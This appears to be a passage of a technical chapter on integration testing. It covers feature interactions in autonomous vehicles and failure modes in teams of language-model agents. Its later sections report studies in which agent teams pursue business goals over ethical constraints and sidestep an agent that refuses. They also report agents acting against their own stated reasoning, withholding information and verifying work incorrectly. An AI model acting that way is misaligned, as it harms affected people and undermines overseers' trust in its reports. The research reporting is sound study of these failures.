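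Whole-system tests can also miss emergent failures if they only check a list of requirements. *Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing* (2021), a slide presentation about one company, concludes that the company's tests against acceptance criteria did not detect emergent behaviour. Experts who read the test data by hand did detect it, but they rarely had time. One difficulty was that people had unstated expectations of the product. The slides give no counts, but the finding is plausible because acceptance criteria only cover what somebody thought to require.

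### Covering combinations

A feature is a function with its own requirements, such as cruise control or emergency braking. A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 10 features give 45 pairs and 120 triples. Testing the 45 pairs in every combination of five kinds of weather, four kinds of road and three levels of light requires 2,700 cases.

Fortunately, one test can cover many pairs at once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes the usual design, a covering array, which is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, or whatever number the engineers choose. Suppose that each of 10 features can be on or off. There are 1,024 possible settings, but six tests are enough to cover every pair:

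| Test | Features switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 5 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| 6 | None |

Each feature is on in three of the first five tests, and no two features have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair of features is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each feature in the pair is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in test 6.

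Features 1, 6 and 9 are never all on together, so these tests would miss a failure that needs all three. Covering every triple takes 12 tests. Tools such as ACTS and PICT generate the arrays. If there isn't time to run every test, engineers can start with the ones most likely to fail.

The same design works for roads and weather. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds a small set of scenarios that covers combinations of two or three parameters, such as speed, road friction and lighting, and adds cases at the boundaries. An array uses categories such as "30 to 50 km/h", so testers still have to choose actual numbers. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a common method is to draw values at random from each interval, often according to how frequently they occur in real traffic.

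A feature can be switched on during a test without doing anything. If no pedestrian appears, pedestrian protection stays idle, and the test reveals little about how it interacts with cruise control. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore measures coverage from what happened during a simulated run, including combinations such as a type of interaction and a level of risk.

Covering arrays are systematic and need relatively few tests, so they make a good first round of testing. They are weaker when a failure depends on exact timing. If a failure occurs only when a pedestrian steps out between 1.1 and 1.3 seconds after the car in front brakes, an array with the values "early" and "late" will probably miss it.

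### Searching for feature interactions

A search can find such timings by using the result of each test to choose the next. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to feature interactions, which it defines as cases where one feature affects another's behaviour. Some interactions are intended, but others are dangerous, for example if emergency braking commands a stop and cruise control overrides it to keep up with the car in front.

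Their test system, SafeDrive, came from the company IEE. It had four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other objects. All four could command the brakes and the throttle, so an integration component decided which command to carry out. The search worked as follows:

1. **Describe a scenario in numbers.** Nine values set the starting speeds of the car and the car in front, that second car's position, the pedestrian's position (two values), direction and speed, the position of a traffic sign, and the density of the fog.
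2. **Simulate it and measure how close it came to an interaction failure.** The measures cover whether a particular branch of the integration component's code ran, whether the component replaced a feature's command with a less safe one, and how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement.
3. **Keep and vary the best scenarios.** For each combination of a branch and a requirement, the program kept the scenario that came closest. It then mixed the values of the selected scenarios, changed some at random and simulated the results.
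4. **Run each failing scenario again with one feature.** If the feature responsible for the broken requirement passed on its own, the failure counted as an interaction. If it failed on its own too, the feature itself was faulty.

The measures combine into a score between 0 and 3. A score above 2 means that the chosen branch has not run. Between 1 and 2, the branch has run, but the integration component has not made the responsible feature's command less safe. Between 0 and 1, the component has made the command less safe without breaking the requirement, for example by reducing 80% braking to 40% when 40% was still enough. A score of 0 means that the requirement was broken. The search can therefore make progress by lowering the score long before the first collision.

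Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested the search on two versions of SafeDrive with different rules for settling conflicts. They compared the full score with two simpler ways of guiding the search, and ran each search 20 times, for 12 hours each time. The table shows the average number of interaction failures per run.

| What guided the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
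| Reaching every branch and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The full score, including unsafe overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search, including those that found almost no failures, reached all branches of the integration component. Full code coverage is therefore poor evidence that features work together. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random. The engineers had not known about them. They agreed that interactions had caused all four and identified ways to change the integration component to avoid them.

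The study covers two versions of one company's system, in scenes with one pedestrian, one car in front and one sign. It also doesn't distinguish goal conflicts from conceptual mismatches, although both were possible in SafeDrive. For example, SafeDrive's emergency braking commands the car to speed up again once a danger has passed. This command means only that one object is no longer in the way. If an integration component took it to mean that the whole road was clear, the car might accelerate towards a pedestrian.

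When engineers use the single-feature rerun on a fault like mismatch A, they have to replace perception with a source that supplies the distances the planner expects. If they rerun the planner with the same perception program, the vehicle hits the obstacle again, and engineers following the rule would blame the planner. *MoDitector* (2025) uses a related idea to find the faulty module. It evaluates the program that predicts other vehicles' movements against the inputs that program received from perception, so that perception's errors are not attributed to prediction. If every module meets its own specification by this kind of measure and the vehicle still crashes, a mismatch between modules is a likely explanation.

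The same group later worked on repairs. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) note in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* that most earlier work on automated repair dealt with bugs in individual programs.

### The moment a car decides to go

In the more recent *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots on a single decision, whether to give way or go first. Another car approaches at the speed limit on a road with priority, and a third stands still beyond the point where the routes meet. The tests vary the tested car's speed and its distance from the meeting point, the approaching car's distance from that point, and how far beyond it the third car stands.

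Being cautious is safe if the tested car can stop before the meeting point. Making progress is safe if two conditions hold:

- The car can accelerate to the meeting point before the approaching car gets there.
- From the speed it has then reached, it can brake before it hits the stationary car.

For each starting position and speed, Li and colleagues could therefore estimate the shortest distances at which going first was safe, and test around those values. Failures were most frequent where the right choice changes from waiting to going first. The autopilots often overestimated the car's ability to get across in time. The table shows the share of test cases in which this happened. The modular autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) have separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning, while the end-to-end ones (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) use learned models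 for the whole task.

| Situation | Modular autopilots | End-to-end autopilots |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with a yield sign | 0.8–31.5% (all four) | 2.5–9.5% (all four) |
| Lane change | 10.5–29.4% (three) | 12.5% (one) |
| Intersection with yield signs | 47.5–61.2% (all four) | 60.3–71.5% (three) |
| Intersection with traffic lights | 16.7–27.9% (two) | 6.7–16.0% (two) |

The autopilots missing from a row had more basic problems, such as never leaving some starting positions, whatever the distances. The tests concentrate on difficult cases, so the percentages are not failure rates on real roads.

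Neither design is consistently better at this decision. The end-to-end autopilots did worse on what Li and colleagues call irrational safety failures, where an autopilot passes a difficult test but fails an easier one, such as one with the approaching car further away. All four end-to-end autopilots did this in at least one situation, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo had such failures, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

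A mismatch between two programs could produce the failures at the transition. Suppose a planner's calculations use an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the control program limits the car to 1 m/s² for passengers' comfort. At 5 m/s and 10 m from the meeting point, the planner predicts that the car will arrive in 1.5 s, but it takes 1.7 s. Another car 22 m from that point and travelling at 14 m/s would reach it in 1.6 s, after the predicted arrival but before the actual one. However, end-to-end autopilots failed in the same way despite having few internal interfaces at which two teams could disagree, so mismatches are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues suspect that the failures occur because the situation is rare and requires very precise calculation.

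Their results also undermine two common shortcuts in testing. Engineers often test the hardest cases and assume that easier ones will pass, which is unsafe if the autopilot is irrational in this sense. They may also restart a simulation halfway through a manoeuvre to save time, but Apollo needed 26 m more to stop when a test began at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Replaying only the last few seconds before a collision may therefore fail to reproduce it.

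### Several autopilots on one road

Most simulated tests put one autopilot among vehicles that follow a script. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that such tests can miss. Two cars avoid colliding when either one runs an autopilot and the other is scripted. When both run an autopilot from the same starting points to the same destinations, they react to each other and collide.

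The search program EVITA looks for scenarios with many varied interactions and as few vehicles as possible. It counts an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path, probably because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. With Apollo on a city map, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while an earlier program, DoppelTest, found 30 collisions of 4 kinds.

The number of kinds of collision is probably the better comparison, because a search can easily find the same failure repeatedly. Li and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of 52 DoppelTest accidents found only four that were logically distinct. But EVITA sorts collisions by point of impact, relative speed and angle, so a single fault could still account for several of its 14 kinds.

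In these experiments, all the vehicles in a scenario ran the same autopilot, so the tests could not detect disagreements that might arise between two companies' autopilots, such as over who goes first at a narrow gap. The scenarios also had at most eight vehicles and no remote operators. Even with four operators, eight vehicles would be too few to reveal mismatch B.

### Adding parts one at a time or all at once

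When engineers add a tenth part to nine that already work together, they create 9 new pairs and 36 new triples. If a test that passed before the addition now fails, they can start with these instead of searching all 45 pairs and 120 triples. This helps considerably with autonomous vehicles, where the original error may be far back in the log by the time the vehicle crashes. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that its outputs keep changing what the sensors detect next.

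A disadvantage of integrating a system in stages is that engineers need stand-ins for the parts they have not added yet, and whoever writes a stand-in builds in their own idea of the missing part. For example, if the planning team assumes that distances are measured from the bumper, its stand-in for perception will report them that way, even if the real perception system does not. Engineers should therefore replace stand-ins early at boundaries where the assumption register lists many differences.

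Integrating everything in one step avoids stand-ins for missing parts, and the first run already includes every interaction. This can be sensible for three or four finished parts, or for systems that already operate separately. With ten new parts, the first run may fail for several reasons at once.

*Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing* discusses a similar choice about what to monitor. Checking a few values for the whole system takes few resources but reveals little about which part caused a problem. Checking every component at each development step helps locate the cause but takes more resources. The slides recommend whole-system checks for the company they describe. A team that adds one part at a time can get some of both benefits by running these checks after each addition.

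### Simulation or hardware

Simulation gives engineers the most control and lets them try dangerous situations repeatedly. EVITA produced a scenario every 27 to 34 seconds in the simpler of its two simulators, and every 76 to 92 seconds with Apollo. No test track can match this rate, so engineers have to use simulation to search through thousands of timings.

Testing on hardware is useful because it includes facts that nobody had to enter into a simulation, such as the true position of the delivery vehicle's sensor. Closed test tracks let engineers control other vehicles and place foam obstacles, while public roads offer more variety but the least control. It makes sense to search for failures in simulation and then repeat the worst scenarios on a track, along with some very simple ones, such as stopping in front of a wall.

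Track tests should record measurements as well as results. Strong brakes on a dry day can prevent the collision in mismatch A, so a tester who writes down only "stopped safely" would miss the evidence of the mismatch.

### Injecting a mismatch on purpose

To check whether their tests would detect a mismatch, engineers can introduce one deliberately. They take an entry from the assumption register, change one side of it, and run the tests. They might add 1.2 m to every distance, send centimetres instead of metres, or delay each message by a second. This is similar to mutation testing, in which software engineers insert small bugs into a program to check that its tests fail.

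Suppose the delivery company has corrected mismatch A and set the planner's margin to 1.5 m. An engineer then adds 1.2 m to the reported distance, and the vehicle stops 0.3 m from the obstacle. It passes a test that checks only for collisions but correctly fails one that requires a gap of 1.3 to 1.7 m. The company therefore needs to check the gap.

To inject a fault like mismatch B, the engineer would make every vehicle send a help request in the same minute. The tests should then detect that some vehicles waited longer than 5 minutes.

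This method is one of the few ways to test the tests themselves, but engineers can inject only mismatches they have thought of, so detecting 18 out of 20 does not mean the tests would catch 90% of unknown ones. Some injected changes are harmless, so someone has to decide whether an undetected change shows a weak test or a tolerant system. Each injection requires another run of the tests, so it is best to inject mismatches in the register's order of priority. Simulation is the obvious place to do this, since a deliberate error on a real vehicle could injure someone or remain in the software by accident.

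### Tests that give the wrong answer

A vehicle can pass a test by luck. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars that approach a merge at the same constant speed and collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at once. If their starting distances differ by more than 10 m, they miss each other even if neither autopilot reacts. A useful test puts the car where it will fail unless it changes its speed.

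The opposite error is to blame the autopilot for an accident it could not have avoided. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated accidents from another search program, AV-Fuzzer. The analysis attributed 151 of them to the scripted vehicles. A team that spends its time on such accidents may never get to the real interaction failures.

Simulators cause a more serious problem when they contain the same misconception as the component under test. If the simulator sends the planner distances measured from the bumper, mismatch A cannot occur in simulation. Adding the real perception program does not necessarily help, because the simulated sensor may also be on the bumper. It is a warning sign if the simulator takes its vehicle dimensions from the planning team's files or skips perception.

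A direct check is to repeat the register's wall test in the simulator and compare the messages that reach the planner. The real vehicle's message contains 6.2 m, the simulated one 5.0 m. Another check is to compare stopping gaps at several speeds. Suppose the planner keeps its margin of 1 m and assumes braking at 4 m/s², but the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² both in the simulator and on a dry track:

| Speed | Gap in the simulator | Gap on the track | Difference |
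|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
| 8 m/s | 2.6 m | 1.4 m | 1.2 m |

Both vehicles stop safely, but the constant difference suggests that the two distances start from different points. If the simulator had the wrong braking strength instead, the difference would grow with the square of the speed. For example, if the simulated vehicle braked at 4 m/s² and the distance had no error, the gaps would differ by 0.6 m at 5 m/s and by 1.6 m at 8 m/s.

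A simulator with one vehicle cannot show mismatch B, however realistic its streets are, because the queue consists of other vehicles. A simulator with 200 vehicles may also fail to show it if help always arrives after 3 minutes, or if the program generates each vehicle's requests independently at random. *WM-Cov* includes recording whether a simulated run is valid, meaning that its outcome is admissible as test evidence. For mismatch B, a run is admissible only if the vehicles share a limited number of operators and can all be affected by the same event.

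Engineers can check, without reading the simulator's code, whether simulated vehicles compete for operators. They turn off every traffic light at once and compare the time to clear the queue with the 150 minutes from the hand calculation. Then they double the number of vehicles. If the average wait stays the same, the vehicles are not competing for operators, and a good result does not show that the system can handle a power cut.

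## Systems built from language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and calls tools over several steps. Companies have begun to connect these agents in teams, where one agent might plan a task, another carry it out and a third check the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a team can be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe.

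Agents in a team mostly exchange ordinary sentences. In the delivery vehicle, perception sends a number, and an engineer can read the code to see how the program calculates it. But when one agent sends another a message that a job is "done", no code defines the word. How the receiving agent acts on it depends on its prompt (the instructions its developers wrote) and the rest of its context (all the text the model receives at that moment, including earlier messages and tool results). A developer can therefore change what a message means by rewording one sentence of a prompt, without changing the interface.

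Each agent also receives only part of the system's state, because its access is restricted or the whole record would not fit in its context. Software can confirm that a message is text, but it cannot type-check the contents, and it cannot run contract or unit checks without defined quantities. A conventional program usually rejects an incomplete command, whereas a language model may supply the missing details. In Reid and colleagues' example, an agent told to "set the counter" may pick a different counter or value from the one the sender meant.

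### Two meanings of "done"

Suppose the delivery company repairs mismatch A with a new planner that subtracts the 1.2 m between sensor and bumper. With the repair in place, it can also reduce the safety margin. It gives the work to two agents:

- The update agent's prompt is "Install the new planner on all 200 vehicles and report when this is done."
- The settings agent's prompt is "When the planner update is done, reduce the safety margin from 1.5 m to 1 m on all vehicles."

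A new planner takes over only when a vehicle restarts, but a new margin takes effect immediately. The update agent copies the files to all 200 vehicles, checks that every copy is complete and sends the message "The planner update is done on all 200 vehicles." The settings agent then reduces the margin. At that moment 60 vehicles are out delivering parcels and still running the old planner. The larger margin kept these vehicles from hitting obstacles despite mismatch A, but the smaller one does not.

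For the update agent, "done" meant that the files were in place. The settings agent's action was safe only if "done" meant that the new planner was driving the vehicle. Both agents followed their prompts, and the message was true in the update agent's sense of the word. Either agent would probably pass a test on its own, because the test's author would have used that agent's meaning.

The company could replace the sentence with a short form:

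| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Vehicles with the new files | 200 |
| Vehicles running the new planner | 140 |
| Source | Version number reported by each vehicle at 15:02 |
| Still to do | Restart 60 vehicles |

An ordinary program could then refuse to change the margin until the second number reached 200, and no model would have to interpret "done".

Reid and colleagues describe a similar invented case, set during a power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements treats "stable" as "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout.

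### What failure records show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 modes, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The latest version covers 1,642 traces, each a record of all messages and actions in one run. The traces come from seven frameworks for building agent teams: AG2, AppWorld, ChatDev, HyperAgent, Magentic, MetaGPT and OpenManus.

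Human experts identified the modes by reading about 150 traces. When they labelled the same traces separately, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model labelled the larger collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

The table gives each mode's share of the recorded failures. The last column classifies each mode by the working definition of a conceptual integration fault, a distinction that MAST does not make.

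| Failure mode | Share | Conceptual mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | No |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | No |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | No |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | No |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Possible, if agents have different criteria for "finished" |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **32.3%** | |
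| Resetting the conversation | 2.2% | No |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Likely: the agent fills a gap with its own interpretation |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | No |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Likely: the sender does not register what the receiver needs |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** | |
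| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Possible, for the same reason as above |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | No, though it lets mismatches through |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Possible, if the checker tests something other than what the user wanted |

The two modes marked "likely" account for about 8% of the failures, and the three marked "possible" bring the total to about 35%. So even counting all five, most failures of agent teams are ordinary defects. The name "inter-agent misalignment" is somewhat misleading, because the largest mode in that category, acting against stated reasoning, occurs inside a single agent.

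Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, looked more closely at this category by selecting cases in which an agent failed to consider what another agent knew, believed or intended. They included a trace only if they could identify the other agent's state from it, see that the first agent had acted without regard to that state, determine a better-coordinated action, and form a clear question with a clear answer. Of the 242 traces they examined, 39 (16%) qualified. In one, a supervisor agent gave account passwords to a Spotify agent that had asked for an access token.

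Two raters placed 17 of 18 sample traces in the same group, so the criteria seem usable. However, 28 of the 39 cases came from one framework with one model, and Ishfaq and Melo had already excluded 258 traces from AG2 in which the agent's partner only executed code. The 39 cases also include simpler mistakes, such as a coding agent putting a time like 09:30 into a field that accepts only an hour from 0 to 23. That error reflects a false belief about the software, and the testing agent should have caught it.

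Ishfaq and Melo turned the 39 cases into questions and used them to train a small language model. The training barely changed the model, and every version passed the same 2 of 28 test questions. The experiment therefore leaves open whether agents can learn to avoid such mistakes from examples.

Conceptual mismatches may be more common when the agents belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that each keep a private context. Repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets have no counterpart there, because they can occur only in a shared process. Agents still fail to ask for clarification, and the boundary between them makes this problem worse.

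Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two frameworks, ChatDev and AG2. In ChatDev, whose agents play the roles of a software company, clearer role instructions raised the share of programming tasks solved from 25.0% to 34.4%. A different workflow, which repeated the work until a senior agent confirmed that it met the reviewers' demands, raised the share to 40.6%. Even this version failed most of the tasks, so clearer roles and an extra check leave many causes of failure in place. The results in AG2 were mixed. Many of the traces come from GPT-4o-generation models, and the shares may well be different for the models of 2026.

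### Agents that are each right but jointly wrong

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, states exactly when an agent lacks the information to act correctly, however capable its model is. Let x be a possible state of the world and C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it. Several states x₁, x₂, … may look identical to the agent. It can be sure of choosing a valid action if and only if, for every such group of look-alike states,

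C(x₁) ∩ C(x₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one action is valid in all of them. The proof is short. An agent that always follows the same rule does the same thing in states that look the same to it, so it is always right only if that action is valid in every one of them. Conversely, if each group has a common valid action, the agent can simply choose it.

The settings agent receives the same message whether 200 vehicles have restarted or only 140. If waiting is acceptable in both cases, the agent can stay safe by always waiting, but the margin will never come down. If the company wants the margin reduced as soon as this is safe, the only valid action is "reduce" in the first case and "wait" in the second, so any fixed rule is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random cannot guarantee a success probability above 1/2, or above 1/k when k indistinguishable states each need a different action.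 More reasoning does not help, nor does discussion with agents that have no further information. A tool that reads each vehicle's planner version solves the problem.

A team can also fail when its agents have enough information, because their views cannot all be correct. Heng distinguishes the two failures with a map ρ from each state of the whole system to the local views the agents would have of it. If two states that need different actions produce the same views, the agents lack information. If the views agree wherever they overlap but no state could produce them all, every agent can pass its local checks while the team is wrong.

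The smallest example has three agents, A, B and C, each with one setting, its data format. A and B must use the same format, B and C must use the same format, and A and C must use different formats. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but all three cannot. This extends the earlier condition on W_A and W_B to three teams, whose assumptions can conflict in the same way. An assumption register that compares only two teams at a time can miss such a conflict.

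Unit conversions can fail in the same way. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of one beam. The design agent converts 1 m to 1,000 mm. The fabrication agent divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40 inches. The cost agent converts this back to metres and gets 1.016 m. Each step looks plausible, and the error is obvious only when somebody compares the last number with the first.

Pairwise checks are enough if the agents' overlaps form a tree, as in a chain or a team where every other agent reconciles only with one central agent. If the overlaps contain loops, pairwise checks may not be enough. When conversions are reversible, engineers need one extra comparison per independent loop. A connected team of 10 agents with 15 links needs 15 − 10 + 1 = 6 extra comparisons.

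A shared limit needs a different remedy. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each proposes to spend 6 before the other's spending appears, each proposal is within the limit, but together they total 12. Heng's solution is to give the budget an owner. This can be a program that refuses any payment beyond the total, or the company can divide the budget into separate quotas.

Heng reports ten studies, four of them experiments in which language-model agents worked with and without the missing information or control:

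| Task | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the current version of a setting when the last log entry is hidden (40 tasks) | 12 to 17 right, about what guessing would achieve | 40 right after one sentence stated the answer |
| Stay within 20 commands as a team (5 runs) | Over the limit in 5 runs | Over in none when software refused the 21st command |
| Notice that something has undone a change to a customer's account (15 runs) | Average score 0.07 with ordinary checks | Average score 1.00 after one automatic notice |
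| Match terms from several vocabularies when each agent sees only two of them (40 tasks) | Hidden conflict in 9 tasks | None after a check of the whole network |

In the first experiment, neither longer reasoning, nor review by a second agent, nor a vote among five answers helped significantly. In a companion study, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assumed in 76 of 80 tasks that the hidden entry had changed nothing, which was always wrong. An agent that receives an ambiguous "done" may make a similar default assumption.

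The second experiment is the most useful for designers. Showing the agents a live count of their commands lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of five runs still exceeded the limit of 20. The limit held in every run only when software enforced it or gave each role a quota. Even with enforcement, only 2 of 15 runs across three tasks met every requirement.

An earlier round of the same experiment also had a conceptual mismatch. The guard counted entries in an internal ledger, the task set limits of between 15 and 30, and the grader allowed 20 shell commands. The guard worked as designed but did not affect the score.

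The other studies are mostly calculations and reanalyses. In public data from programs that match vocabularies, Heng found that 23 of 45 complete networks contained conflicts that no pairwise check could detect. For example, several programs in effect treated "author" and "author of a paper" as the same category. These results are the paper's best evidence that such conflicts arise without anyone planting them, though Heng treats the conflicts as warning signs because a flagged chain of matches is not always wrong. Conventional tools did as well as Heng's software when they already had the relevant information. In a jet-design exercise, a standard solver and Heng's guard both reached a consistent design in all 86 cases.

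Heng, who works at Tote AI, built the tasks that contain the hidden log entry and injected the failures in the customer-account experiment. Some comparisons have only five runs each. The experiments show that the mechanism exists and that an enforced check can stop it, but they do not measure how often it causes trouble in ordinary use.

### Wrong answers that a team agrees on

Many teams of agents work by debate, in which each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance and programming, then classified 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Their taxonomy has six broad categories of failure: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of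 tools and evidence. One debate can fall into several categories.

Recovery failures, in which the agents had a chance to correct an error but did not, occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates, and consensus failures in 83.4%. To test the categories, Pitre and colleagues asked people to describe, before seeing the taxonomy, what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

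A comparison with 500 successful debates makes these figures easier to interpret, since 91.2% of the successes also contained at least one error:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

When a whole team keeps a wrong framing, its agents share a false belief, so comparing their answers will not reveal it. Teams whose agents all ran on the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more recovery failures, which suggests that they coordinated easily but had the same blind spots.

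Letting the agents retrieve outside documents helped most, reducing their failure rate on two sets of factual questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. These results fit Heng's theorem, because retrieving a document adds an observation, while adding agents with the same information does not. The agents ran on open models, some quite small, so stronger models might recover more often.

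### AI organisations compared with single agents

A constraint on a whole job can also disappear when a team divides the job into parts. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model. They call behaviour "aligned" when it follows the published specification on which the developer trained the model.

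The teams had 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with that specification. Ten were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One was about how a regional bank could increase its profits. According to regulators, the lender Countrywide Financial had tried to do this through discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks. In one, a news site gets more views if it recommends misinformation. In the other, a hospital saves money if it treats fewer patients who may have sepsis.

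On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused requests more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. But after all refusals were removed, about 78% of the gap remained for Claude Opus 4.1, the main model tested. A language model graded the consultancy proposals, and human ratings of 74 of them showed the same gap.

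Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the division of work. Agents worked on narrow sub-problems and dropped constraints that applied to the whole. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped e-mailing it and carried on, which made the team as a whole less likely to refuse. Adding a simple review step did not close the gap.

As with the shared budget, everyone's work affected the constraint but nobody was responsible for it. This case fits the working definition only partly, because the developer had trained the model behind every agent to follow the specification, so an agent that proposed something harmful had also failed individually. A case would fit better if a coding agent minimised treatment costs because it assumed the target had already been checked for safety, while the manager agent relied on coding agents to object to unsafe targets. Shen and colleagues, several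 of whom work at Anthropic, claim only that realistic scenarios with such a gap exist, not that every model shows it.

### Finding the gaps before deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a team of agents in four stages, so that early mistakes do little damage. For the delivery company's update, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the company does | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
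| Simple simulations | Describes ten vehicles to the agents, three of which have not restarted | The settings agent reduces the margin anyway |
| Sandbox | Runs the real prompts and tools on an isolated copy of the fleet's software | The installation tool reports "success" before a restart |
| Pilot | Lets the agents update five real vehicles while an engineer watches | Some vehicles do not restart for days |
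| Full deployment | Monitors the planner version and margin of every vehicle | A new vehicle model restarts differently |

If a later stage contradicts an earlier one, the company should find out why before continuing. A pilot can also look better than the final system because the engineers supervising the pilot quietly correct misunderstandings between the agents.

A language model may give different responses to the same input, so one successful simulation proves little. Reid and colleagues suggest repeating each run and rewording the prompts without changing their intended meaning. The company could replace "done" with "complete" or "finished" and see whether the settings agent behaves differently. It could also withhold a fact from one agent, give an ambiguous instruction or make a tool fail. To allow for differences between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues multiply the observed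 failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 5, for example, a rate of 2% becomes 10%. Choosing the factor requires judgement. Reid and colleagues present the approach as a toolkit for a field that has no mature standards yet.

A more permanent protection is to keep shared facts in a database that ordinary software controls, with the software accepting or rejecting changes the agents propose. Heng's budget and customer-account experiments provide direct evidence that this works, but they also show that the software must check the right quantity and recheck facts that may have changed since an agent read them. In another part of the customer-account experiment, a figure changed after an agent had read it. Ordinary checks let the agent act on the old figure in all 10 runs, while software that recorded what the agent had read prevented this in all 10.

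The evidence for structured hand-offs is less direct. Clearer roles helped ChatDev, and Heng's first experiment shows that one explicit fact can help a lot, but neither tested a form like the one for the planner update. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a form might have helped. In a chain of agents that estimated a probability, the later agents gave a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. A required field for the evidence would at least have made it easier to see that the evidence was missing.

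However, forms can have the same ambiguity. A "status" field with the value "complete" is no clearer than the word "done". Each field needs a definition, and having software fill in facts such as version numbers is safer than having an agent describe them.

People also need to read traces, because agents often fail without any error message. For each hand-off, a reviewer can compare what the sender had established with what the receiver's next action required. In the update example, the sender had established that 200 copies were complete, but the action required 200 restarts. Reviewers should rely more on what the agents did than on the reasons they gave because, as Reid and colleagues note, a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its action.

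Language models can help with this work but need supervision. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, reports that several models used as judges sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed, even when given the same final response and correct answer. The automatic labels of Pitre and colleagues did better, scoring 0.84 out of 1 against agreed human labels on the detailed categories. Reid and colleagues advise comparing any such judge with human reviewers on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the task, the team or the model changes.

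Reviewers should read successful traces as well as failed ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Repetition may therefore be a normal part of exploring a problem. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, since it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

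### Whether one agent would do as well

The simplest way to avoid bad hand-offs between agents is to use a single agent. Cemri and colleagues began their work because teams of agents often performed only slightly better than single agents on popular benchmarks. Ishfaq and Melo cite research in which taking the best of several answers from one model frequently matched or beat a team using the same amount of computation.

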